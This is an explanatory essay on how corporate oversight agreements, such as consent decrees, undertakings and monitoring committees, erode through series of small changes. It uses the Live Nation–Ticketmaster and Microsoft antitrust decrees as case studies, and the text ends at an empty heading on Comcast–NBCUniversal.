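# Protecting oversight agreements from gradual erosion through many small changes

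## What an oversight agreement is and how small changes weaken it

An oversight agreement gives someone outside a company's management continuing power to watch or restrain the company. Governments and courts often ask for one as a condition of approving a merger or change of ownership, or when they settle a lawsuit over past conduct. The overseer is the person or body that holds this power, such as a monitor, a regulator, an attorney general, a committee, or the board of a nonprofit. A company can defeat the agreement by openly breaking it, but the agreement can also weaken slowly through changes that nobody could challenge in court.

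A hypothetical company agrees with a regulator to set up a safety committee of outsiders who can veto any product release. In the first year, the company moves its riskiest product to a sister company that never signed the agreement. In the second year, its lawyers narrow the definition of "release" to exclude trials with selected customers, who number forty thousand. In the third year, the committee's only analyst takes another job, nobody hires a replacement, and the briefing before each vote shrinks from two days to an hour. No step breaches the agreement, and the committee still meets and keeps its veto, but together the changes make the veto nearly useless.

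Erosion here means the loss of an overseer's practical power through a series of changes, none of which is clearly a breach. The committee's practical power depends on its right to say no, the products that fall under its veto, timely facts about those products, and someone who can make sense of the facts. To see that these have dwindled, the committee needs a baseline, which is a record of its powers, staff, information and subject matter on the day the agreement began. Without that record, it will compare this year's briefings with last year's and notice only a small reduction in length.

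### The legal forms

Oversight agreements come in several legal forms, which differ in who can enforce them and who can change them.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent decree: a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment | The parties, through the court, which can punish a breach as contempt | The court, usually at a party's request |
| Undertaking: a promise a company gives a government or regulator in return for permission | In UK merger law, the authority that accepted it, and anyone who suffers loss from a breach | The authority, which can vary it, release the company or accept a new undertaking |
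| Agency order: a command a regulator issues under a statute | The agency, through penalties or the courts | The agency, within limits the statute sets |
| Contract or memorandum | The parties, and outsiders only where the law or the text gives them a right | The parties together |
| Company policy | Ordinarily nobody outside the company | The company alone |

These categories are less distinct than the table suggests. For instance, a regulator may take action against a company that misled its customers about its own policy. The wording of a memorandum between a company and an attorney general, such as the one OpenAI signed with California in 2025, determines how far a court would enforce it.

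British merger law shows how much force an undertaking can have. Under Section 94 of the Enterprise Act 2002, a company has a duty to comply that it owes to everyone a breach may affect, and anyone who suffers loss can sue. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. Section 94AA, fully in force since January 2025, adds financial penalties for a company that fails to comply "without reasonable excuse". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can impose them itself in most cases. But both remedies require the company to have broken its undertaking, and erosion involves no breach, so the invented company would not be liable under either section.

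The right to change an agreement matters as much as the right to enforce it. A company can rewrite its own policy if it dislikes it, but a company under a consent decree has to persuade a judge, so it has more reason to take quiet steps that don't need a judge's approval. We would therefore expect erosion to be most indirect under the strongest legal forms. The overseer may also change. The explanatory notes to the Enterprise Act 2002 name the Office of Fair Trading and the Competition Commission as enforcers of undertakings, which are promises companies make to regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority took over from both in 2014, so companies that had made promises to the old bodies then answered to a new one with different staff and habits.

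### Why small steps go unchallenged

The classic account of this problem is *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's Cold War book *Arms and Influence* (1966). It explains how a state can use "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to fight over, to get around a rival's promise to resist it. Schelling's example is a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, so he is not yet "in". If the parent allows that, he stands up, with no more of him under water than before. Then he wades without going deeper, and then goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Before long, the parent is only telling him not to swim out of sight.

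The tactic works because every commitment is vague at its edges. Schelling found areas of doubt "even in the most carefully drafted statutes and contracts", and observed that even people who guard their rights jealously overlook a minor trespass when litigation costs too much. A commitment does not operate below some threshold, and nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. An intruder can therefore test it with a small step and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody objects, the step becomes a precedent and the threshold moves.

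Schelling's example of landlords is closer to how a committee loses staff and briefings. The landlords rarely throw a tenant out, because force provokes a fight. Instead, they turn off the water and electricity and wait. This does little on the first day and not much more on the second, and there is no particular moment when the tenant must resist or give in. Leaving an analyst's position unfilled weakens a committee in the same way, whether or not anyone intends it to.

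Even a conscientious overseer lets small steps pass when challenging each one would lose more than it saves. Suppose a challenge uses up 10 units of legal fees, staff time and goodwill, and each step does 3 units of harm. Even a challenge that is certain to succeed leaves the overseer 7 units worse off, so no single step is worth challenging, though ten steps together do 30 units of harm. The total harm first exceeds 10 units at the fourth step, when it reaches 12, but by then the first three steps are settled practice, and challenging the fourth recovers only 3. The overseer gains only if it can challenge the steps together. A cumulative trigger, a rule that adds up changes since the baseline, is meant to make that possible.

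Even without such a rule, fighting the first step may be worthwhile because it may deter the company from taking the other nine. If it does so with probability *q*, the fight is worth 3 + 27*q*, which exceeds 10 once *q* is above 7/27, or about 26%. So an overseer that foresees a long series should fight early, over something that looks trivial. But at the first step the overseer does not know that nine more will follow, and often the company does not know either.

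Schelling similarly wrote that salami tactics sometimes fail, and he believed the Soviet Union had misjudged how far it could go in Cuba. Since nobody can get a reputation for honouring a vague commitment in every detail, he suggested that it may help to get one for being "occasionally unreasonable", so that others are less tempted to exploit loopholes. This advice suits a superpower better than a regulator, because officials have to give reasons and treat like cases alike, and a judge is unlikely to support an agency that chooses its cases at random.

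Losses of power also compound. If each of ten steps removes 5% of the overseer's remaining power, the overseer keeps 0.95¹⁰ of what it had, or about 60%. After fourteen such steps, it keeps less than half. A reviewer who compares each step only with the one before sees a 5% loss every time, and has to compare with the baseline to see the 40% loss after ten steps.

The effects of the four changes on the invented committee multiply, because its veto stops a dangerous launch only if the agreement covers the launch and the committee spots the fault. Suppose the move to the sister company puts a third of dangerous launches out of reach, and the new definition of "release" excludes a quarter of the rest. Suppose also that the missing analyst and the short briefings each cut the committee's chance of noticing a fault by a third. The committee then stops 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, of the dangerous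 launches it would once have stopped, even though no single change took away more than a third.

### Drift, layering, conversion and displacement

Political scientists have found the same pattern in laws and public programmes. In their introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complained that research on rich democracies tended to understate how much institutions were changing, or to classify every change as "minor adaptive adjustments". An overseer that approves each step without scrutiny makes much the same mistake. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) follows Streeck and Thelen in sorting such change into four types.

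In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them changes. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the US minimum wage, which isn't indexed to inflation and so loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Layering adds new rules on top of old ones. Mahoney and Thelen mention a school system that introduces vouchers and changes nothing else, which slowly strains the neighbourhood schools and their local funding. Conversion turns existing rules to a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but Hacker and colleagues describe how corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing was itself "in restraint of trade". Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, either suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as when people in China and Cuba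 moved to market institutions that competed with the state's.

Drift can be accidental or planned. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) describes the planned case closest to corporate oversight. Until 1974, the American states alone regulated private health insurance. That year, a clause that hardly anyone noticed in a federal law on workplace benefits exempted all health plans that employers financed directly from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to stop Congress from amending the clause, which they did fairly easily. Although no state repealed its insurance rules, the rules covered less and less.

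The invented company did something similar when it moved a product to a sister company: the committee kept its powers, but they no longer covered that product. The empty desk and the short briefings are examples of drift through neglect. The new meaning of "release" is conversion if the lawyers only reinterpret the word, and closer to layering if they add an amendment. Setting up a second, friendlier review board alongside the committee would also have been layering.

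The types are useful to anyone drafting an agreement because they suggest how it might be weakened, although theorists disagree about which kinds of rules are prone to drift. Hacker expected drift where formal change is hard and the rules leave little discretion to those who carry them out, because actors who can neither repeal a rule nor bend it will let it become outdated. Mahoney and Thelen, who adapted Hacker's scheme, also tied drift to settings where formal change is hard, but to rules that leave *wide* discretion. On their account, tight wording makes both conversion and drift less likely, and opponents turn to layering. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as drift. Mahoney and Thelen include lax enforcement, and point to US workplace safety law, whose results have varied with how vigorously each administration enforced it. Hacker was mainly describing rules that stay the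 same while the world changes. An oversight agreement can drift in both ways at once. A precise list of covered products encourages the company to build something that is not on the list, while a loose promise of "adequate briefings" lets the company cut the briefings back. Tighter wording would protect the briefings but could well make it easier to avoid oversight by building unlisted products.

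### Erosion and legitimate adaptation

Some changes to an oversight agreement should be allowed. Over a ten-year agreement, circumstances will arise that its drafters did not foresee, and an overseer that blocks every adjustment will also do harm. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for deciding which changes to a consent decree are justified.

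The case began in 1971, when inmates sued over conditions in a Boston jail that dated from 1848. In a 1979 consent decree, officials promised a new jail with 309 single cells. They expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226, but it rose, and in 1985 the trial court let them build a larger jail. In 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, which would bring the capacity to 610. The trial court refused. It applied an old and very strict standard that required a party to show a "grievous wrong", and it added that a separate cell for each detainee was perhaps the most important thing the inmates had won.

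The Supreme Court held that this was too rigid and sent the case back. A party that wants to change such a decree must show a significant change in fact or law, and the new terms must be "suitably tailored" to it. Changed circumstances may qualify if compliance has become much more onerous, unforeseen obstacles have made the decree unworkable, or enforcement would now harm the public. A party cannot change the terms just because they are "no longer convenient", and it will ordinarily get no relief if it anticipated the problem when it signed. The new terms should only solve the problem that the new facts created, and the Court warned against rewriting a decree down to the constitutional minimum.

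The test is a good one for oversight agreements generally, though it is uncertain how widely it applies in law. *Rufo* concerned a public institution, and *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) found lower courts divided over how far the flexible standard applied to other decrees. This question matters for antitrust, and the old standard came from an antitrust case against meat-packing companies.

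Suppose the invented company used to launch two products a year and now ships small repairs every week. The committee cannot vote on each repair, so a definition of "release" that leaves out repairs is tailored to the new facts. A definition that also leaves out trials with forty thousand customers goes well beyond what the weekly repairs require. The sheriff also had to go to court, argue for the change and carry the burden of proof before he could put two inmates in any cell. In erosion, the company acts first, and the overseer has to discover the change and bear the burden of objecting to it.

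An overseer can do some of that work without waiting for a dispute. Section 92 of the Enterprise Act 2002 requires the CMA to consider from time to time whether companies are keeping their undertakings, and whether a change of circumstances calls for varying an undertaking or releasing a company from it. Separately, it requires the CMA to keep the effectiveness of undertakings under review. The invented company would pass a compliance review every year, but an effectiveness review could catch the erosion if somebody had recorded what the committee could do at the start.

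## Live Nation and Ticketmaster: a merger decree that left room for interpretation

In January 2010 the US Department of Justice and seventeen states sued to stop Live Nation, the country's largest concert promoter, from merging with Ticketmaster, its largest ticket seller. The parties settled the same day. The settlement let the companies merge under a ten-year consent decree, which a federal court in Washington entered that July.

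A promoter signs artists, carries the financial risk of their concerts and often chooses where they play. A primary ticketing company handles the initial sale of tickets, usually under an exclusive contract with the venue, and earns a fee on each one. *Non-Self-Enforcing Remedies and the Recent Modification to the Ticketmaster/Live Nation Merger* (Coleman and Weiskopf, 2020) reports that Ticketmaster served more than 80% of major American concert venues in 2008, while Live Nation promoted shows that brought in a third of those venues' concert revenue. Live Nation had also just started selling tickets itself, so the merger removed a serious rival to Ticketmaster. The Justice Department also feared that the merged company could tell arenas to use Ticketmaster or lose Live Nation's concerts, which few arenas could do without.

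### The bans and their exceptions

The decree, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2010), combined structural remedies, which change who owns what, with conduct remedies, which leave the company whole but restrict what it does. The structural remedies required Ticketmaster to license its ticketing software to AEG, a rival promoter and venue owner, and to sell Paciolan, a business that let venues sell tickets through their own websites.

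Under the conduct terms, the company could not "retaliate" against a venue for using or considering another ticketing company. Retaliation meant refusing concerts, or offering them on worse terms, "for the purpose of punishing or disciplining" the venue. The company also could not "condition or threaten to condition" its concerts on a venue's staying with Ticketmaster. Conditioning meant "explicitly or practically" requiring a buyer to take one service to get another.

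But the company could still bundle its services "in any combination" and exercise its "own business judgment" about how to compete, as long as it respected the bans. "Pursuing a more advantageous deal with a competing Venue Owner" was not retaliation. Separate offers for concerts and ticketing counted as conditioning only if no reasonable buyer would be expected to accept them. Evidence that Live Nation had stopped putting shows in a venue or group of venues was "not alone sufficient" to establish a violation.

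These exceptions were sensible. Promoters move tours because of a venue's size, its rent or the route between cities, and a court that treated every lost concert as retaliation would in effect guarantee bookings to any arena that dropped Ticketmaster. But the exceptions also meant that whether the company had violated the decree often depended on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely see.

### Threats that could pass for booking decisions

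Suppose an arena manager is about to choose a new ticketing company, and a Live Nation promoter calls to say that next year's tours may go to a competing arena. The decree prohibits the call as a threat if the ticketing contract prompted it, but protects it as ordinary bargaining if the other arena offered a lower rent, and the manager hears the same words in both cases.

AEG (2026), a competitor with a stake in the result, gives examples of blunt and veiled pressure in its comments to the court. When the Xcel Energy Center was considering dropping Ticketmaster, Live Nation threatened to move all its shows to a rival "across the river". The Gwinnett Center, which used AEG's ticketing company AXS, asked why it had lost a show and whether there was an issue. A Live Nation representative answered: "Issue? – three letters. Can you guess what they are?" The representative named neither AXS nor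 any consequence.

Bundling could also erode the decree. Suppose the company promises an arena twelve concerts a year if it uses Ticketmaster and ten if it doesn't. A reasonable manager might still take the ten, then nine the next year and eight the year after. The decree didn't say how low the number could go before the separate offer became a sham.

The rule on evidence made it hard to count such losses together. A venue that averages 3.5 Live Nation shows a year, with bookings arriving at random, would still get none in about 3% of years (*e*^−3.5), so one empty year after a switch of ticketing company proves little. If three such venues leave Ticketmaster, chance alone would leave all three without shows the following year about once in 36,000 times. Real bookings are less random, since a weak touring year affects every venue at once, but a pattern across venues is still much better evidence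 than a gap at one of them. Because the rule covered a "group of buildings", even the pattern could not establish a violation without other evidence, such as a witness or an email.

### What the Justice Department found

By the end of 2019, the Department of Justice had witnesses. Its *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) describes six venues, which the Department left unnamed to protect those that had given evidence.

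| Venue | What the Department alleged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A (2017) | A Live Nation promoter came to a meeting about ticketing and threatened to withhold concerts | The venue chose a rival. Live Nation had expected to book three or four shows a year there, and booked none in the next year |
| B (2017) | A Ticketmaster vice president warned that the venue would see no Live Nation shows | The venue chose a rival and Live Nation stopped discussing bookings, then resumed when the venue returned to Ticketmaster a month later |
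| C | Ticketmaster's president threatened a "nuclear" response | A venue executive believed the venue was on a blacklist |
| D (2018) | A senior Ticketmaster executive warned twice that the venue could lose concerts | The venue renewed with Ticketmaster despite a competitive rival bid |
| E (from 2012) | Live Nation executives repeatedly threatened to divert concerts | The venue chose a rival, and its Live Nation shows fell by an average of almost 50% between 2011 and 2015 |
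| F | Ticketmaster's president suggested that Live Nation book more shows at a nearby competitor | The venue had already switched to a rival, and its Live Nation shows fell significantly over two years |

In one sentence of its motion, the Department said the violations began in 2012, and in the next it said they began shortly after the decree was entered in 2010. The latest violation it knew of took place in March 2019. IQ Magazine's *Live Nation-Ticketmaster consent decree extended* reports that Live Nation strenuously denied the allegations and argued that the ticketing market had become more competitive. Because the company agreed to amend the decree, the court did not have to decide who was right.

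If the venues' accounts are accurate, most of these threats were plain breaches of the decree, which the Department maintained was clear as written. Loose wording therefore explains only part of what went wrong. Executives made the threats in private, to venues that had good reason to keep quiet because they still needed Live Nation's concerts. An executive at Venue C recalled Ticketmaster's president saying he would deny the conversation. About eight years passed between the first threats to Venue E and the Department's motion.

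The Department also lacked a baseline, because the decree did not require Live Nation to report how many shows it planned or booked at each venue. The Department could inspect the company's records on request, but it took an investigation to find the forecast of three or four shows at Venue A that made a year with none look so suspicious.

The Department of Justice wrote that by 2020, venues expected to lose concerts as a matter of course if they left Ticketmaster. This expectation eroded the decree, because an arena manager who renews with Ticketmaster out of caution, without hearing from Live Nation, has no breach to report. AEG later said the threat "need not be spoken to be effective". Schelling had advised the defender of a commitment to get a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, but by the Department's account, Live Nation got that reputation instead.

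### The amended decree of 2020

The court entered an amended decree on 28 January 2020. In the Department of Justice's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020), Makan Delrahim, then head of the Antitrust Division, said that Live Nation "broke the promises they made to the court and the American people".

The Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Amended Final Judgment* (2020) first clarified the decree's wording. The bans now expressly covered "one or more" concerts, so the company could not argue that it was free to withhold some as long as it did not withhold all. The definition of providing live events now included the concerts themselves as well as the services behind them, a reading Live Nation had disputed. The company also gave up any argument that plaintiffs must identify the particular shows it had withheld. But the amended judgment kept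 the exceptions for bundling and business judgment, as well as the rule that lost shows alone could not establish a violation.

The bans and related terms would run for another five and a half years, to the end of 2025. Most ticketing contracts last three to five years, so nearly every venue's contract would come up for renewal at least once while the bans applied.

The amended decree also created a monitoring trustee, an outsider whom the Department selected and the company paid, with full access to staff, books and records relating to compliance. The Department proposed Mark Filip, a partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Ticketmaster Entertainment, Inc. et al*. Live Nation had to report any potential violation within seven days after its managers learned of it, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. At the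 start of every ticketing negotiation, the company had to give the venue a copy of the decree and encourage it to report potential violations. It also had to release the venue from any contractual duty to tell Live Nation about such a report. This change directly addressed the venues' silence, although a venue that reported a threat would still need concerts from Live Nation.

Live Nation agreed to pay $1 million per violation, so the Department had less need to prove how much harm each threat had caused. However, a single violation covered everything the company did to a venue under the same ban during one contract cycle. Ten threats therefore carried the same $1 million penalty as one, while threats followed by retaliation carried a $2 million penalty because they broke two bans. Counting small acts together usually helps an overseer, but here it limited the penalty, which did not deter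 further threats to a venue after the first. If the Department detected one case in five, the expected penalty for threatening a venue would be $200,000 for an entire contract, though a court could also hold the company in contempt.

The company paid $3 million towards the cost of the investigation. For four years after the decree expired, any plaintiff, including a state, could still sue over a violation that happened while it was in force.

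### Making small violations worth pursuing

Some of these terms came from a wider policy. In *Improving the Antitrust Consensus*, Delrahim (2018) announced four terms that the Antitrust Division would insist on in future civil settlements. Kully (2018), in *DOJ's Antitrust Division Demands Easier Path To Proof Of Settlement Violations*, reports that Delrahim called the new terms "non-negotiable".

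The most important term lowered the standard of proof. Before 2018, the Department needed "clear and convincing evidence" that a company had broken a "clear and unambiguous" provision to have it held in contempt. Under the new decrees, the Department need only show that a violation is more likely than not. Deniable violations tend to leave evidence that falls between the two standards. Suppose "clear and convincing" means 75% confidence, though the phrase has no fixed figure. A judge hears about an ambiguous phone call followed by a year without concerts, and is 60% sure that the venue's choice of ticketing company explains both. The claim would fail under the old standard but succeed under the new one.

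Live Nation's amended decree also let a court enforce terms that were ambiguous on their face, as long as they were stated "specifically and in reasonable detail". The court would interpret them in light of the decree's aim of restoring competition. Before the amendment, Live Nation could have raised any ambiguity in the text as a defence.

Under fee-shifting, a company that loses an enforcement case repays the government's costs. In the earlier example, a challenge cost the overseer 10 units and prevented 3 units of harm, so it was never worth bringing. If the overseer recovers all 10 units whenever it wins, a case with probability *p* of success is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive once *p* exceeds 10/13, or about 77%. Fee-shifting alone makes only these strong cases worth bringing, but the lower standard of proof raises the chance of winning, so more cases pass the threshold.

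Delrahim's policy also let the Department seek a one-time extension of a decree if a court found a violation, so a small breach could have a large consequence. If the overseer values the extra years at 20 units, the same case is worth bringing once *p* exceeds 10/33, or about 30%.

The remaining term helps companies. It lets the Department end a decree after a set number of years by notifying the court and the company. This makes it quick to end a decree that is no longer needed, but it also allows a Department that has lost interest to give up its oversight without persuading a judge.

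### Conduct remedies or a breakup

Delrahim was sceptical of conduct remedies, even ones with better terms. In the same speech, he asked how "a small team of lawyers" could restrain capable executives "day after day for years". Two years later, his division extended the Live Nation decree, which depended on this kind of supervision.

The American Antitrust Institute (2020), a nonprofit that promotes competition, objected to the extension and quoted an earlier speech by Delrahim in support. It argued that the merged company still had the same profit motive, and so a strong reason to look for "workarounds". The Department relied on smaller firms to report violations, and they feared retaliation. The Institute therefore expected the amended decree to fail the same way the original had. It wanted the Department to separate Ticketmaster from the concert and venue businesses, or to make the company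 sell enough of its ticketing business to remove its incentive to threaten venues. It also complained that the Department had asked the court to skip public comment.

Coleman and Weiskopf, economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, explain why antitrust agencies usually prefer structural remedies. If a company has to sell off a product to an independent buyer, the buyer competes for its own profit and nobody has to watch it. A company that promises not to raise prices still has a reason to raise them, so someone has to keep checking and work out which price rises have innocent causes.

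There is still a case for conduct remedies, because a merger may bring benefits that a sale would destroy. Live Nation and Ticketmaster argued that merging would lower prices by reducing the number of firms taking a share of each concert's revenue, although the Department thought they could achieve many of the gains without merging. Coleman and Weiskopf suggest that agencies may accept promises about conduct when these are easy to monitor and carry a punishment, and when a structural remedy is impractical or has drawbacks of its own. A promise not to threaten people in private is much harder to monitor than a promise to charge a published price, and the 2010 decree also had no fixed penalty.

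Structural remedies can fail too. The 2010 decree included some, yet in 2018 Ticketmaster still sold tickets for 80 of the top 100 arenas, according to a *New York Times* report that the American Antitrust Institute quotes. The decree left the promoter and the main ticket seller in the same company, so it did not remove the incentive that worried the Justice Department.

### One enforcer settles and the others continue

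In 2024 the Department and a group of state attorneys general sued Live Nation as a monopolist and asked the court to break it up. The amended decree was due to expire at the end of 2025, and the trial opened in Manhattan in March 2026. A week into the trial, the Department signed a settlement with Live Nation without its state co-plaintiffs.

*Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) lists the main terms. Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster and accept the ban on retaliation for another eight years. It would give up 13 concert venues, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years and set up a $280 million fund for the states' money claims. It would also cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15% at its own amphitheatres.

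The new ban would come with new exceptions. AEG objects that Live Nation could justify a booking decision by citing a ticketing company's "capabilities", projected demand or production needs, and calls these exceptions "easy to invoke and hard to disprove". It also estimates that the settlement would open only about 170 of some 7,500 events a year at major venues to rival ticket sellers. AEG would gain from a harsher outcome, but the 2010 business-judgment exception had much the same weakness. Independent venues and the ticketing company SeatGeek also asked the judge to reject the deal (Houghton, 2026, *NIVA, Rivals Slam Live Nation's DOJ Settlement*). Diana Moss, who signed the American Antitrust Institute's 2020 letter, filed comments on this version too, now for the Progressive Policy Institute (2026).

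The Department responds that its settlement would free artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. This is a serious argument, because appeals against a breakup could run into 2028, while the settlement could take effect once the judge approved it.

Thirty-three states and Washington, D.C. carried on with the trial and won a unanimous verdict on 15 April 2026. The jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized primary ticketing at major concert venues. It also found that Live Nation had monopolized large amphitheatres and had illegally made artists use its promotion services to play there. Fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket, which antitrust law triples to $5.16. The verdict concerned the antitrust laws rather than the decree, so it did not settle the old dispute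 over what happened at Venues A to F. *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Live Nation asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the states had not proved economic harm to venues and that emotion had swayed the jury.

By late November 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian had not ruled on the verdict or the settlement. Under the Tunney Act, he can approve the settlement only if it is in the public interest. If the verdict stands, he will hold a trial without a jury on remedies in February 2027 at the earliest, and the states will ask him to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation.

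If the Department had been the only plaintiff, its settlement would have ended the trial before a verdict. Having several enforcers makes it less likely that one decision to give way will end oversight. If two enforcers each have a 40% chance of settling for weak terms and decide independently, there is a 16% chance that both will. If the same pressure moves both, the chance may be close to 40%. The Department answers to the president, while state attorneys general answer to different voters. Houghton writes that in October 2026 Live Nation disclosed White House contacts from before the deal, including a call between its chief executive and President Trump. The disclosure does not prove that the contacts shaped the settlement, but such a call would give state officials little reason to drop their case. A bipartisan group of them has since asked the judge for details of the negotiations, according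 to Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*.

However, the states had already joined the Department's lawsuit, and the case was before a jury when the Department settled. A state that had to investigate and prepare such a case alone might have given up much sooner. In 2020, when the Department agreed to amend the decree, seven states declined to say whether they would oppose the change, but the court entered the amended decree within three weeks and Live Nation was not broken up.

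Having several enforcers also has drawbacks. A company gains less from settling with one of them if the others can continue their cases, so it may offer less. It could also face conflicting orders. The Department's settlement would let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster, but the states want Live Nation to sell it. The same judge will decide both questions, which makes conflicting orders less likely.

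## Microsoft and Comcast–NBCUniversal: decrees with an end date

Live Nation's decree was extended by several years after the Department of Justice accused the company of violating it. Microsoft's was extended from five years to eight and a half, although no court ever found that Microsoft had violated it.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that the company had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, but threw out the trial judge's order to split it in two. Rivals found it hard to enter the market because buyers wanted the operating system with the most programs, and programmers wrote for the system with the most buyers. The Netscape browser and Java threatened Microsoft's monopoly because programs written for them could run on any operating system. Microsoft had used exclusive deals and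 licence restrictions to hold back both products.

The Justice Department and nine states settled with Microsoft. A second group of states, led by California, went to a hearing on the remedy and won a nearly identical judgment. The decree issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in November 2002 barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that installed competing software. It also required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows computer exchanges information with a Microsoft server, so that other companies could build servers that worked with Windows.

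Merger decrees typically last ten years (Gelfand and Ewing, 2013, *Be careful what you wish for*). Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly chose five years for Microsoft because she thought nobody in 2002 could design a remedy to suit the software industry of 2012. The decree would lapse on its fifth anniversary "unless this Court grants an extension". The only ground it named was a pattern of "willful and systematic violations", which allowed one extension of up to two years. The judge also refused to approve the settlement until the parties added a broad clause that let her modify the decree on her own initiative.

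A technical committee of three software experts monitored Microsoft's compliance. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, gave it a permanent office on its campus and let it study the Windows source code. If Microsoft objected to the committee's expenses, it had to prove in court that they were unreasonable. These terms protected the committee from losing staff and information, which happened to the safety committee in the earlier example. But the technical committee's members could not testify or speak publicly about their work, and the plaintiffs could not use its findings as evidence and had to gather their own for any enforcement case.

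The judge later called the committee one of the most successful parts of the decree. It helped the plaintiffs obtain changes to Windows Vista before its release. California's group had opposed such a committee, but came to rely on it and sent its own expert to work alongside it.

### How late work lengthened the decree

The protocols were due in August 2002. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008) reports that by July 2003, about ten writers had produced 5,000 pages of documentation and four companies had taken licences. Complaints that the documents were incomplete began in January 2004. Microsoft issued a major revision that December, and the parties agreed on a plan to fix the remaining faults by early 2006. By October 2005, the earliest expected completion date had slipped to October 2006.

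In May 2006 Microsoft stopped correcting errors one at a time and started rewriting the documents, with more than 210 employees involved. By January 2008 about 630 people were working on them and on similar documents for the European Commission, and the committee still listed more than 900 unresolved problems.

At each stage Microsoft negotiated a new plan, so nobody asked Judge Kollar-Kotelly to find a violation. The company's cooperation was useful, but it also kept the plaintiffs from meeting the decree's one stated ground for an extension. She wrote that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with the protocol section, even though she had never held the company in breach. The decree lasted as long as it did because of the parties' agreements and the broad clause she had insisted on in 2002.

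| Date | Who wanted the extension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Microsoft and all the plaintiffs | Protocol terms extended from November 2007 to November 2009 |
| January 2008 | Ten states and Washington, D.C., opposed by Microsoft and the Justice Department | Nearly all the other terms of the states' judgments extended to November 2009 |
| April 2009 | Microsoft and all the plaintiffs | Surviving terms extended to May 2011 |

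Besides moving the date, the 2006 agreement gave the plaintiffs a right to request up to three more years, which Microsoft promised not to oppose (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment*, 2006). It also required Microsoft to keep Robert Muglia, a senior vice president, in charge of the rewrite unless the court agreed otherwise. Microsoft would refund all royalties on the protocols until the plaintiffs judged the documents substantially complete, so delay now cost it money.

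The contested extension came in 2008. In October 2007, the Justice Department told the court that it would not seek more time for its own judgment because it did not think the legal standard had been met. It then filed a brief opposing the states' request for five more years. Except for those on protocols, the Department's terms lapsed in November 2007, while the states' terms remained in force.

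The two sides disagreed about that standard. The states relied on *United Shoe* (1968), in which the Supreme Court let the government seek stronger terms when an antitrust decree had failed to achieve its "principal objects" after ten years. Microsoft relied on *Rufo*, the jail case, which requires a significant change of circumstances and a remedy tailored to it. The appeals court in Washington had already applied *Rufo* to antitrust, though it had suggested that *United Shoe* governs requests from the side that won the decree. Judge Kollar-Kotelly found that the states had met both standards, so she did not choose between them. Nobody had foreseen the delay in 2002, and she reasoned that nobody could have foreseen it at any later point either, because it grew gradually. Her ruling is a helpful precedent for overseers facing erosion because it treats a series of small slippages as one large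 change.

Microsoft argued that a delay over protocols did not justify extending the rules on computer makers and competing programs. The judge replied that the terms were meant to work together. For example, a company that used the protocols to build a media server might then need the other rules to protect it as it tried to get its own media player onto Windows computers. But she granted an extension of two years instead of five, noting that a finding of wilful violations would have added only two. She reasoned that five years without such a finding would not be "suitably tailored".

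She also conceded that the extension could not recreate the opportunities rivals had lost. Suppose access to the protocols is worth 10 units in the first year and loses a fifth of its value each year as technology changes. Five years of access starting on time are worth about 34 units. Five years starting five years late are worth about 11, so an extension of equal length restores less than a third of the lost value.

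By 2009 the plaintiffs wanted a definite end. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments*, they chose an eighteen-month extension, which they considered long enough to make another unlikely. The revised expiry clause still let the plaintiffs seek eighteen more months, but they could not cite an unreleased version of Windows as a reason, since Microsoft would always be preparing one. In April 2011 the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) and the states reported that the documents were good enough, and the decree expired on 12 May.

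In its statement *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the Department credited the decree with opening the market. It also said Microsoft "no longer dominates the computer industry" as it had in 1998, according to *US anti-trust oversight of Microsoft ends Thursday* (2011). It is hard to say how much of that change came from the decree. Microsoft had argued in 2007 that computing over the web was already doing what the protocol terms were designed to do.

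### Comcast–NBCUniversal: an end date that did not move

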